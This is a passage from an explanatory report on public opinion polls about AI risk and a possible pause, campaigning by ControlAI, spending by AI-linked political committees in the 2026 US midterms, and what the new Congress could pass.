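Polls also give a less clear answer when they mention China. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, 64 per cent said AI is developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Yet the CBS poll found that Americans wanted their country to develop AI faster than China does. People can think AI is developing too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead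 of China, but they would have to decide which matters more to them if someone proposed that the United States stop alone.

The sponsor of a poll can influence its result, although the institute campaigning for caution got the lowest support for a pause in 2023. The 2024 fight over SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on AI safety and liability, is a clearer example. The AI Policy Institute's polls found majorities in favour. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more voters against it than for it. Its question included the claim that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Support for safety and liability rules can also shrink when opponents describe the costs.

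### Extinction among other worries

In the ABC poll, 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, including 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 per cent).

The public was uneasy about AI before the events of the summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg centre's second survey, of 1,320 adults, was almost finished when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and 68 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So the attack seems to have affected politicians' actions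 more than voters' opinions.

Public concern faded somewhat while governments were dropping the subject. Gallup found that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The question covers every kind of harm, so the figures may be a poor measure of concern about extinction.

It is harder to tell how many people would vote on the issue. Shortly before the November elections, HR NEWS wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. But the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling, without naming the pollster, in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor". A voter can also call several issues a major factor,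 and the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills.

Opposition to data centres also grew the fastest in 2026. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, the share of Americans against new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The rise in the share wanting more regulation of AI was too small for the surveys to detect reliably.

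### Opinion in other countries

A worldwide pause would need support well beyond the United States. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew did not survey China. In early 2024, University of Queensland researchers asked 1,141 Australians about the 2023 Statement, and about eight in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was a larger share than in the American poll, and the survey took place several months after news coverage of the Statement had faded.

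### ControlAI's parliamentarians

The campaign group ControlAI tries to turn concern about AI into political support by briefing legislators. Leticia García Martínez, who met more than 70 British politicians for the group between late 2024 and May 2025, found that few were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary and a former AI minister, had backed the group's campaign.

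The politicians who backed the campaign signed a statement that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. They did not ask for a pause. They are a small minority, since Westminster alone has more than 1,400 MPs and peers. The campaign shows that politicians from several parties will publicly endorse the concern after someone explains it to them. It is weaker evidence of how they would vote if the government and the industry explained the other side.

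### The midterm elections

US Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Democrat Sherrod Brown used the issue to help unseat a Republican senator in Ohio. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

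Two networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* covers their results in the midterms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
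|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Largest known contest | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Alex Bores, who lost |

Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's main AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

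The two industries' committees lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. This is probably better evidence about the cryptocurrency industry than about the AI industry, because the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis in The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the AI networks' change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. Democrats also did well across the country, so some of the industry's candidates would have lost anyway.

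Neither network campaigned for a pause. They disagreed mainly about how strict regulation should be and whether a federal law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Some winners did talk about larger dangers, including Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who mentioned human extinction in his victory speech to accuse technology executives of building bunkers for themselves. People who voted for him might have wanted a halt, cheaper electricity or simply a Democrat.

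### What the new Congress could pass

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Representative Casar wants the Democratic majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Miller and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey promised enough subpoenas to require "new forests". Committees can investigate AI companies without the president's consent, so hearings are the easiest step to predict.

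Legislation will be much harder. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, a bill will generally need 60 votes in the Senate. It will then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Democrats will need Republican votes, which are easier to find for testing and reporting rules than for a ban. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. The bipartisan safety bill that Senator Cruz was helping to negotiate would probably have a better chance of passing than the Sanders–Casar ban.

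Public opinion favours the milder measures too. In a May Fox News survey, 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A legislator from either party could probably vote for compulsory testing without angering many voters. Labow also reports that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, so neither has yet become the party voters trust on the issue.

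The polls are much weaker evidence that the public would keep supporting a pause. They measure a first reaction to a short question, and most don't mention how long the pause would last, whether China would join or what people would give up. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16 per cent expected a negative one. Opponents would tell the 57 per cent that a pause was delaying cures, and nobody has yet measured how many of them would change their minds.
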